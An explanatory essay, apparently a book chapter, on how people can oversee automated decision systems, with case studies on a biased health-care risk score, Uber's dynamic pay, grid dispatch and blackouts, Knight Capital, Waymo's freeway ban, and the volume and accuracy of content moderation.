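Smart Check's training label, "investigation worthy", recorded investigators' conclusions, which the city admitted left room for subjective judgement. The label was a proxy, and the classic example of a misleading proxy comes from American health care.

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra attention to patients with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped choose these patients. Its risk score predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent were put forward automatically, and doctors were asked about those from the 55th to the 96th percentile, according to a summary from Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the researchers.

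Cost is a plausible measure of sickness, since sick people tend to cost more, but Black patients received less treatment than equally ill white patients. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, puts the difference in spending at $1,801 a year on average. The algorithm therefore gave a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient. At the score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, according to the health-care foundation NIHCM. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those the algorithm put forward automatically, but would have made up 46.5 percent if it had treated equally sick patients equally. Because the programme takes a fixed share of patients, this correction would move places from healthier white patients to sicker Black patients.

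Some common checks would have missed the problem. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both races. Comparing referrals with the population would also have looked reassuring, because Black patients were overrepresented among automatic referrals. They made up nearly 18 percent of those referrals but 12 percent of the sample, which had 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The fault appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with the patients' health. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that conventional validation would have cleared cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity.

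The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data. Becker's Hospital Review reports that among nearly 3.7 million patients, the manufacturer found 48,772 more chronic conditions in Black patients than in white ones. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original study covered one algorithm at one medical centre, a limitation the national analysis partly addresses. The manufacturer and the researchers then built a version that predicted a combination of cost and chronic illness, which reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure. They did this by changing what the algorithm predicted, which is a much smaller job than rebuilding it or repairing the inequality in the data.

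Within a day of the study's publication, New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose Optum business made the algorithm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. They told the company to prove that the algorithm wasn't biased or stop using it. This put the burden of proof on the party with the data. The study had depended on researchers obtaining a hospital's scores and medical records together.

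### Matching drivers and riders

Threshold decisions treat people one at a time, at least on paper. Matching can't do that, because a driver who goes to one passenger is no longer available to another. Suppose that two drivers are free and two riders have just asked for a car. The table shows how many minutes each rider would wait for each driver:

| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 1 | 2 |
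| Driver 2 | 3 | 9 |

Sending driver 1 to rider 2 and driver 2 to rider 1 gives the riders a total wait of 2 + 3 = 5 minutes. This is the best assignment if the objective is the riders' total waiting time and each driver can take one rider. The obvious method, matching the nearest pair first, sends driver 1 to rider 1 and leaves driver 2 for rider 2, for a total of 1 + 9 = 10 minutes. Ten drivers and ten riders can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all.

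Rider 1 now waits three minutes instead of one, so that rider 2 can save seven. If she complained, the company could truthfully say that its software had worked as intended. It could instead adopt a rule that whoever asks first gets the nearest driver. If rider 1 had asked first, this rule would raise the riders' combined wait from five minutes to ten. Some people would accept the longer wait in exchange for a queue they can understand.

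Neither total includes effects on the drivers. If rider 2 is going to the airport and rider 1 to the next street, the switch takes a good fare from driver 2 and gives it to driver 1. Over a few thousand trips, an objective based only on riders' minutes could leave some drivers much poorer than others without anyone deciding that it should. Giving the next job to the driver who has waited longest would help, but pickups would be slower.

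### Ranking people for work

On some labour platforms, the client chooses the worker and the software decides who appears in the search results. Taskrabbit, where people hire help with household jobs, uses availability, location, price and business factors, while Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, uses a "Job Success Score". *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) cites research by Alex Wood and colleagues, who found that such systems steered work away from lower-rated freelancers without closing their accounts, sometimes enough to threaten their livelihoods.

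A suspended worker at least has a date and a decision to contest. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 over automatic suspensions of drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber said it would appeal. A freelancer who slips from the first page of results to the third over several months has no such date or decision. Like the courier on a quiet evening, she cannot tell whether the algorithm caused the drop, because, as Wang notes, the cause could also be falling demand, changed tastes among clients or an edit to her own profile.

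Wang suggests that platforms keep records linking each change in a worker's ranking or eligibility to a date, a job category and the work available at the time. A reviewer could then compare similar periods and check whether the platform had recorded a rating correctly. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers restrictions on access to assignments, but a right to have a decision reviewed is hard to use if nobody can identify the decision.

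### Pay set trip by trip

Uber used to set British fares by time and distance, keep 20 percent (later 25) and pay the driver the rest. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and across the rest of the country by that summer. The software now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers can't see what a passenger paid for a trip, and Uber bars them from asking.

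EU and UK law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds on them. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers, to pool the responses to such requests for 258 UK drivers. The data covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each response came as 40 to 45 files with no common trip number, so the researchers matched payments to journeys by time. The files included passengers' fares, except for a gap of about a year from February 2022.

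The researchers compared average hourly pay in the years before and after the change, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel and insurance:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour driving to or with a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Uber prefers to count only the time spent on a job, while a UK employment tribunal also counted the waiting in between. Dividing one row by the other suggests that drivers were on a job for about 60 percent of their logged-in time before the change and about 53 percent after it. By this estimate, roughly four fifths of the fall in pay came from longer waits between jobs. Drivers in the study blamed a recruitment drive. A regulator who looked only at the rate for each trip would miss most of the loss.

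The averages also obscure differences between drivers. Of the 114 with data throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The 21 tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered, but the researchers found no clear difference between the two groups in experience or hours worked.

Uber's share is the most disputed result. The mean cut stayed at 25 percent, as Uber says, while the median rose to 29 percent. Both can be true. For example, if Uber's cuts on five trips are −5, 25, 30, 35 and 40 percent, the mean is 25 percent and the median is 30. (A cut is negative when Uber pays the driver more than the passenger paid Uber, which does happen.) Uber also took a higher percentage of more expensive fares, so the mean cut per trip understates its share of total fares. If it takes 10 percent of a £10 fare and 40 percent of a £40 fare, the mean cut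 is 25 percent, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, or 34 percent.

This helps explain how the amount Uber had left after paying the driver rose 38 percent for each hour on a trip, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Prices rose steeply between the two periods, and Binns and colleagues mention an inflation adjustment only for pay, so the real increase may be smaller.

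They also tested how predictable pay was. A statistical model trained on trips from 2022 predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average every time. But a model trained on 2023 predicted 2024 about as well as such models had before the change. So pay still followed a pattern, but what drivers had learned over years had lost its value, and a single driver would have trouble finding the new pattern without other people's data.

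Pay may come to depend on the driver as well as the trip. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was working on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. A company that knows which drivers accept low offers could send them more low offers. The study does not show that Uber does this.

Uber rejected the findings, saying "We do not recognise the figures in this report", according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). It added that UK drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, and that they receive a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber got from their trips. The higher total doesn't contradict the study, because total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or they drive for longer. The breakdown is more relevant,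 but Uber subtracts passenger discounts and third-party fees when it calculates its share and the researchers don't, so the two sets of figures would differ even if both were correct.

The study covers only 258 of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and people who sign up with a campaign group may have had more trouble with Uber than most. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. Uber could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing hourly figures for all its drivers, including waiting time.

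TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) reports that Worker Info Exchange's international arm brought a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam in September 2026, for drivers in seven countries. The claimants say dynamic pay has cost affected UK drivers an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, a figure the consultancy Oxera calculated for them. This shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the Oxford study, because the same campaign supplied the drivers' data for that study.

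### What to ask of an allocator

An overseer should first ask what the system maximises, and should not accept "efficiency" as an answer. The operator should be able to name a quantity with a unit, such as minutes riders wait or expected profit per trip. No outsider can currently name that quantity for Uber's pay system.

Overseers next need to find out which constraints the system works under and how much each one slows or otherwise worsens the service. An operator can rerun last month's decisions with a rule switched off and compare the totals. If a rule that protects drivers adds eight seconds to the average pickup, people can debate whether the protection is worth the longer wait. Without that number, the company can just say that the rule would ruin the service.

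The next question is which proxy the system uses and what anyone has compared it with. The comparison has to use something other than the system's own target, because more data on cost would never have shown that cost was a poor measure of need.

The hardest question is who loses, because answering it requires comparing the algorithm with an alternative, such as the caseworkers, the nearest-driver rule or the fixed commission. It also requires figures for individuals and groups, since an average can stay at 25 percent while most drivers do worse. Some of the losers may not be in the data at all, such as people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find them.

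## Setting limits in advance for power grids, traffic and vehicle fleets

A welfare office can set an application aside until someone has time to read it, but a power grid can't wait for a person to review a fault. When a tree touches a high-voltage line, a protection relay that measures the line's current and voltage has to trip a circuit breaker within a few hundredths of a second. Otherwise the fault can damage equipment and throw nearby generators out of step.

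| Decision | Typical interval |
|---|---|
| A relay disconnects a faulty line | 20 to 100 milliseconds |
| A traffic signal extends or ends a green light | 1 to 5 seconds |
| A grid operator's software resets the output of power plants | about 5 minutes |

A person waiting for a lamp to light up takes about a quarter of a second to press a button once it does. A driver takes about a second and a half to brake for something unexpected. Diagnosing a problem takes far longer. Designers of nuclear plants often assume that operators will do nothing useful for the first 10 to 30 minutes of an accident.

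Relays act too quickly for anyone to approve their decisions, and approving a traffic signal's decisions would take one person per junction who did nothing else. The grid software runs every five minutes, but each run sets the output of hundreds of power plants, and an operator who rejected the result would need another one that balanced supply and demand before the next run. People can instead decide beforehand what the software may do and what should stop it.

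### Dispatching power within limits

Dispatch means deciding how much each power plant generates. Dispatch software minimizes total cost, subject mainly to the constraints that supply must equal demand and that no power line may carry more than its limit.

Suppose that customers at B need 100 megawatts (MW). A plant at A generates power for $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line from A to B can carry only 60 MW. A plant at B charges $50. If a and b are the two plants' outputs, the software has to solve this problem:

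minimise 20a + 50b, where a + b = 100 and a ≤ 60

It takes as much of the cheap power as the line allows, so a = 60 and b = 40. The cost is 20 × 60 + 50 × 40 = $3,200 an hour. Without the limit, the plant at A would supply everything for $2,000 an hour.

The limit also makes the price at A differ from the price at B. In many markets, the price at each place is the cost of supplying one more megawatt there. At A that costs $20 an hour, because the plant there has spare capacity. At B it costs $50, because the line is full and only the local plant can supply more. One more megawatt of line capacity would therefore save $30 an hour.

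Power grid dispatch software calculates the cost of a limit as a by-product, whereas an overseer of a ride-hailing company would have to ask the company to rerun old decisions to learn what a rule costs. Here the limit costs $1,200 an hour, or about $10.5 million over a year of constant demand.

The limit is partly a choice. Lines overheat and sag if they carry too much, but engineers usually also require the network to survive the sudden loss of any one line or plant. Suppose two parallel lines connect A and B, and each can carry 60 MW. Together they could carry 100 MW, but if one failed, the other would have to carry all 100 MW and would soon fail too. The engineers therefore cap the pair at 60 MW. The plant at A loses sales every hour, and customers at B pay more, to guard against a failure that may happen once in several years. Someone has to judge whether the protection is worth the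 cost, and can do so without time pressure, months before any line fails.

### Who loses power first

The line limit is an access rule, since it keeps 40 MW of cheap power out of B. Customers also face an access rule when supply runs short. If the plant at B can produce only 30 MW, the two plants together supply 90 MW, and customers who use a total of 10 MW have to go without.

Two mechanisms determine which areas lose power when electricity runs short. The faster one responds to the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 cycles a second in North America and falls when demand exceeds generation. Relays cut off preselected districts when the frequency drops to set levels, starting at 59.3 cycles a second in Texas. In the slower one, the grid operator orders local utilities to shed a certain number of megawatts. The utilities choose which circuits to cut, usually rotating the outages and sparing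 circuits that serve hospitals.

Texas used the slower mechanism in February 2021, when a winter storm disabled many power plants. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, ordered cuts that reached 20,000 MW, and more than 4.5 million people lost power. Frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, many more plants could have disconnected to protect themselves, probably taking the whole grid down. Utilities had exempted so many circuits from the cuts that they could not rotate outages among the rest, so some homes went without power for days. They had also failed to exempt many natural-gas facilities, often because the owners had never registered them as critical. Cutting power to those facilities reduced the supply of gas to power plants, which made the electricity shortage worse.

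Data centres have since made the order of disconnection a political dispute. Under Senate Bill 6, a Texas law of June 2025, sites that draw at least 75 MW and connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that allows them to be disconnected remotely during an emergency. By ERCOT's rule of thumb that a megawatt serves about 250 homes at peak times, disconnecting one 300 MW data centre would spare about 75,000 homes. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, proposed in August 2025 that some new large customers without their own power supply should have their power cut first. Technology companies objected that this discriminated against one class of customer, and PJM withdrew the compulsory version.

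The companies prefer to be paid for voluntary reductions. They also point out, fairly, that a data centre's size doesn't reveal whether it runs a hospital's records or an emergency-call system. But most large data centres have backup generators and most households do not, so cutting the data centres first will usually do less harm. The cutoff date in the Texas law is harder to defend. It spares owners the cost of refitting old sites, but two identical buildings can have different places in the queue because one opened a year earlier.

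### The alarms of August 2003

Someone still has to notice when a system is approaching limits set in advance. On 14 August 2003, in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, the software that should have alerted operators to a failed line stopped working at about 2:14 pm, and nothing on their screens showed this. The server it ran on failed at 2:41. A backup server took over, with the alarm program still stalled, and failed 13 minutes later. Computer technicians restarted the servers but didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

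Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines carrying less than their rated limits sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. Neighbouring utilities telephoned about odd readings, but FirstEnergy's operators put more trust in their own screens, which showed no alarms. According to the joint US-Canadian task force that investigated, nobody in the control room realised for over an hour that the computers were malfunctioning.

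At 4:05 pm another major line disconnected, and the failure spread out of Ohio. Within about seven minutes more than 500 generating units had shut down, and some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 could have prevented the spread. That is about a fortieth of the demand that lost power across the region. The operators had the authority to do this but didn't know they needed to.

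The regional coordinator, MISO, should also have caught the problem, because it had its own software for estimating the state of the grid. But an analyst who was correcting a data error that afternoon turned off the setting that ran the software every five minutes and forgot to turn it back on.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, had warnings and a limit, but neither was connected to anything that could stop its software. On 1 August 2012, Knight began using new code for routing orders. A technician had failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders happened to switch on that function, which kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had already been filled.

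In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. The company lost more than $460 million, or around $10 million a minute.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight shows that some of the failures had little to do with speed. Before the market opened, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. Staff also had no clear instructions on when to disconnect the system, so they tried to repair it while it was trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers then began to misfire too.

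A cut-off switch would have helped even if a person had to operate it. Knight would have avoided most of the loss if someone had stopped all trading after five minutes, without knowing the cause.

### Waymo's cars on the freeway

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, depends on preset limits for thousands of cars. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while workers removed crash debris. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

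California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard". Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It continued its service on city streets and its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

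Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May 2026 and issued a recall in June, after its cars drove into closed work zones more than a dozen times, by Potter's count in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The cars returned to freeways in July with updated software. Rivers reports that the November recall lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. The recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November the only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

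Remote staff are a limited safeguard against such mistakes. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo explains that its agents advise a car only when its software requests help. They usually respond within seconds, but the software can reject their advice, and they cannot steer the car. Specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 they had done this only in training. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

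Nobody watches the cars continuously, so they get less human oversight than the "human on the loop" arrangement of a control room provides. The software has to detect when it needs help, and a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may not request it.

A vehicle that asks a remote agent for help can also get a wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that federal investigators found one Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the vehicle incorrect information. All seven companies that the office questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo argued in its letter that the number of requests isn't informative because the software resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. That seems a good reason to publish both the number of requests and the number that the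 software resolves first.

### One fault in every car

Waymo's injury record is very good, and the ban does not contradict it. The company calculates that over 271 million miles its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). This implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026.

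The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, also found that Waymo's vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the difference ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco.

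But an average over millions of miles is a poor guide to rare situations, and injury figures omit the closed-lane incidents because nobody was hurt. The software's mistakes are also distributed differently from people's. Suppose that 200 cars pass a roadworks closure each night and that every human driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading it. About one night in five or six, at least one driver enters the closure. Now suppose that all 200 cars run the same software, which misreads one closure layout in 1,000. The average number of intrusions is the same, but when the software misreads a layout, all 200 cars drive in.

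The three cars on Route 101 look like a small case of this. When one car enters a closure, that is evidence about how every car in the fleet would behave there, so the operator should route the others away at once and work out the cause later. An overseer would learn much more from testing one car's software on a hundred different closures than from inspecting a hundred cars in the same situation, which reveals hardly more than inspecting one.

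A regulator that watched only injuries could need several weeks to be sure that the injury rate had changed, which would be too slow. At the rate implied by Waymo's figures, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week has two or three injury crashes a week. If a software update doubled the rate, the count would rise to five or six, but six or more would occur by chance in about one week out of 17 even if the rate had not changed. Closed-lane entries, hard braking and police interventions would give an earlier signal.

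A single update can correct a shared fault everywhere, but regulators can't assume that it will. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began examining whether a Waymo update had failed to stop its cars from passing school buses. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). California's DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lets them back on freeways, which is a better test of a fix than the release of an update.

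### How engineered controls fail

Hard limits, such as the 60 MW limit on the line from A to B, fail if they apply to the wrong quantity. The 2003 blackout spread beyond Ohio when a relay disconnected a line that was critical to the grid, as it was set to do. The line was carrying a heavy current at low voltage, which the relay measured as a distant fault even though the line had not short-circuited.

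A rate limit caps how much a system can do in a given time, which gives people longer to notice an error. The cap is hard to set because it has to allow for the busiest legitimate minute. Knight normally handled around a tenth of US share trading, so a cap on its total orders might have let much of the faulty trading through. A cap on the shares traded for each customer order would have worked far better, since the software should not buy 10,000 shares for someone who asked for 100.

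Automatic halts stop a system when a measurement crosses a threshold. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading programs responded to one another's sales and US share prices plunged within minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then paused trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds. The pause was too short for anyone to diagnose the problem, but it interrupted the programs' reactions to one another. Prices steadied and then recovered.

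In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and ended it for the day after a 7 percent fall. As prices neared the thresholds, investors hurried to sell before they lost the chance. On 7 January trading ended within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule after four days of trading. People who know where a threshold lies may change their behaviour as they approach it, a problem that designers of power-grid relays don't face.

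A safe fallback is a state that a system enters when it can't continue normally. For a driverless car, this usually means pulling over or stopping. A grid has no equivalent, because disconnecting one line pushes its power onto others. Even a fallback that is safe for one car can be harmful when hundreds of cars use it at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff were once on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco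 over past failures*. Some robotaxis blocked others. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car separately.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called this an "operational management failure" and did not blame the cars' software. Waymo had designed the confirmation requests for a smaller fleet. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company can now send instructions to all its cars in a regional outage, so they don't need to ask about traffic lights that are out. This removes the backlog of requests, but a mistaken instruction would also reach every car.

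A staged rollout exposes a few users or places to a new system before the rest. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved Waymo's updated safety plan for a larger operating area and a new type of vehicle. A stage can reveal only the problems that occur during it, so a month without incidents on freeways is weak evidence that the vehicles can handle lane closures if few lanes were closed. Knight also installed its code in stages, over several days, but had no second person check that all eight servers matched. The operator should decide before each stage what result would stop the next one, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad result afterwards.

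An independent alarm shares as little as possible with the system it monitors. Many traffic signals have a good example, a separate device in the roadside cabinet that measures the power going to the lamps. If two conflicting directions both have a green light for about half a second, the device overrides the main controller and sets the junction to flashing red. It can do this without identifying the fault, but it relies on a list of which greens conflict, which a technician can get wrong. FirstEnergy's backup server was much less independent, because it inherited the program that had stalled on the first server. An alarm should also send a regular signal that it is working, so that a missing signal warns operators that it may have failed.

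### Systems nobody designed together

Each of these controls can work as intended and still cause trouble in combination with someone else's. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips within 82 seconds, because automatic equipment kept trying to restore the line. Many nearby data centres had backup systems that counted such dips. After three within a minute, these systems switched the site to its own generators and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. About 60 data centres disconnected from the grid almost at once, removing 1,500 MW of demand.

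The grid then had too much generation, and its operators had to act to bring the voltage down. The line's automatic restoration and each data centre's counting rule were sensible on their own. The danger arose because many sites had similar settings, which the grid operator had not planned for. Cutting off large data centres in an emergency, as the Texas law allows, could cause a similar disturbance if utilities disconnected too many at once.

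Testing each system separately would not have revealed this. Someone has to collect the settings from all the owners and simulate a disturbance across the whole network. A grid operator can demand the settings as a condition of connecting a new data centre, but has less leverage once the site is running. No one has comparable leverage on city streets, where the power company, the traffic department and several robotaxi companies each control part of what happens during a power cut.

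## Working out how many decisions people can check

Relays on a power line act too quickly for anyone to review. Online platforms usually leave more time, since a moderator can restore a video the day after software removed it, but the number of decisions also makes review difficult. The best count comes from the EU, where a platform that restricts someone's content has to give the user a statement of reasons and file a copy, without personal data, in a public database. On 2 September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements from the previous 180 days. They came from 367 platforms, and 43 percent of the decisions were fully automated.

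That is about 21 million decisions a day, or 245 a second. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each case and six hours a day on reviewing can check 720 cases a day, so checking everything would take about 29,000 reviewers on duty every day, including weekends. If each works 220 days a year, the platforms would have to employ about 49,000. They would need ten times as many if each case took five minutes, which is more realistic when the reviewer has to watch a video and read the rule it supposedly broke.

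### What the count contains

The total mostly reflects one shopping service. As Maynard explains in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements, almost all of them about products it delisted as out of scope for the marketplace.

The total also varies widely. The European Commission's *Search “Statements of reasons”* page showed 2.4 billion statements on 23 June 2026, ten weeks before the count of 3.8 billion. In mid-April 2025 the Commission had counted 10.7 billion. By the same arithmetic, checking them all would have taken 19,000 reviewers in June 2026 and 83,000 in April 2025. A change in how one or two marketplaces filter or report their listings could produce swings this large. Europeans are unlikely to have posted four times as much forbidden material in early 2025.

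Social media alone gives a much smaller number. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected all the statements that the EU's eight largest social platforms filed in the second half of 2025. There were 630 million, or 3.4 million a day. Checking each for 30 seconds would take about 4,800 reviewers on duty, which means employing about 7,900. TikTok alone had 6,354 moderators for the EU in 2024. So a large social platform can't use the volume of restrictions as an excuse for not checking them, although 30 seconds may not be enough to check them well.

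Restrictions, however, are only the decisions that are easy to count. A platform also decides, at least by default, to leave everything else up, and it files no statement about those decisions. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide, about 0.5 percent of uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. This implies about 35 billion uploads in three months, with 199 left up for every one removed. Looking at each upload for 30 seconds would take about 530,000 reviewers.

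Ranking decisions are even more numerous. X's software considers about 1,700 posts each time a user opens the app, so about 12,500 openings produce as many decisions as the EU database receives in a day. A statement of reasons for each decision would be useless because nobody would read it.

### TikTok's removals

In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU, 94.1 percent of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. It had 3,738 moderators for the EU, 64 more than six months earlier but 41 percent fewer than the 6,354 that Euronews (2024) reported for the first half of 2024.

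TikTok could have a person check all of these removals. It made about 575,000 a day, which at 30 seconds each would occupy 800 reviewers on duty, or about 1,300 employees. That is roughly a third of its moderators, who already have other work, such as handling users' reports and appeals. TikTok may be right that checking every removal isn't worth the money, but it should present this as a decision about cost rather than a physical impossibility.

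Social Media Today reports that TikTok made 112 million removals in the second half of 2025, 93.8 percent of them automated. TikTok said that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions had been "confirmed as correct". If so, about 2.5 million of the 105 million automated removals were wrong, or nearly 14,000 a day.

The figures for the first half of 2025 look much better. In an August 2025 announcement, TikTok reported 27.8 million removals and an accuracy of 99.2 percent. Even if all those removals had been automated, an error rate of 0.8 percent would mean only about 220,000 mistakes. Six months later, removals had quadrupled and the error rate had tripled, which suggests at least eleven times as many mistakes.

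The software did not necessarily get worse. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that the 112 million included comments for the first time, as well as videos, livestreams, advertisements and product listings. Comments are short and often depend on a joke or a quarrel further up the page, so software may misjudge them more often. TikTok could settle this by publishing the accuracy for videos alone in both periods.

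### What "correct" means

The 2.5 million figure is reliable only if TikTok has a reliable way of deciding whether a removal was correct. In its first report under the DSA, TikTok (2023) wrote that the relevant measure of its automated moderation was the outcome of users' appeals. If the company still measures accuracy this way, it probably misses most of its mistakes, because a wrong removal that nobody appeals counts as correct.

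Suppose software removes 1,000 videos and 100 of the removals are wrong. If 25 of the people whose videos were wrongly removed appeal and win, the platform records 25 errors and reports an accuracy of 97.5 percent, although the true figure is 90 percent. If appealing became harder and only 10 of them did so, the reported accuracy would rise to 99 percent.

TikTok's worldwide figures give some reason to doubt the error rate it reported for automated decisions in the EU. In the last quarter of 2025, it reinstated 8.4 million videos after further review. That is 4.8 percent of the number it removed, twice the EU error rate. The two percentages cover different places and kinds of content, so they don't contradict each other, but reinstatements include only the mistakes that somebody caught.

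The 97.6 percent also covers only removals. It measures what engineers call precision, the share of removals that were right. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking content that the system removed. Software that removes 100 posts, 98 of them rightly, and misses 900 others has a precision of 98 percent and a recall of about 10 percent. A platform can usually raise its precision by removing only the most obvious cases, so an overseer who sees only one of the two figures can't tell whether the system has improved. According to Maynard, the EU's standard report templates, in force since July 2025, have tables for both, broken down by service and language.

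### Measuring errors with a sample

Nobody has to check 105 million removals to learn how many were wrong. A random sample, in which every removal has the same chance of selection, is enough. If a share p of removals is wrong and a reviewer checks n of them, then in about 95 samples out of 100 the estimate will differ from the truth by no more than

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 2.4 percent and n = 22,500, this margin is 0.2 percentage points, so the reviewer could say with reasonable confidence that the error rate lies between 2.2 and 2.6 percent. The total number of removals does not appear in the formula, so 22,500 cases would work about as well for a billion removals as for 105 million.

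Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The table assumes that each case gets ten minutes, so that a reviewer finishes 36 a day:

| Margin around a 2.4% error rate | Cases to check | Reviewer-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 900 | 25 |
| 0.5 points | 3,600 | 100 |
| 0.2 points | 22,500 | 625 |
| 0.1 points | 90,000 | 2,500 |

Reviewing the sample in the third row would take three people about a year. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 105 million removals would take over 200 times as long and would probably produce a worse estimate, because hurried reviewers make mistakes too. But reviewers would find only about 540 of the 2.5 million wrong removals in the sample. The other people affected would not benefit unless TikTok used the results to improve its software or to look for similar cases.

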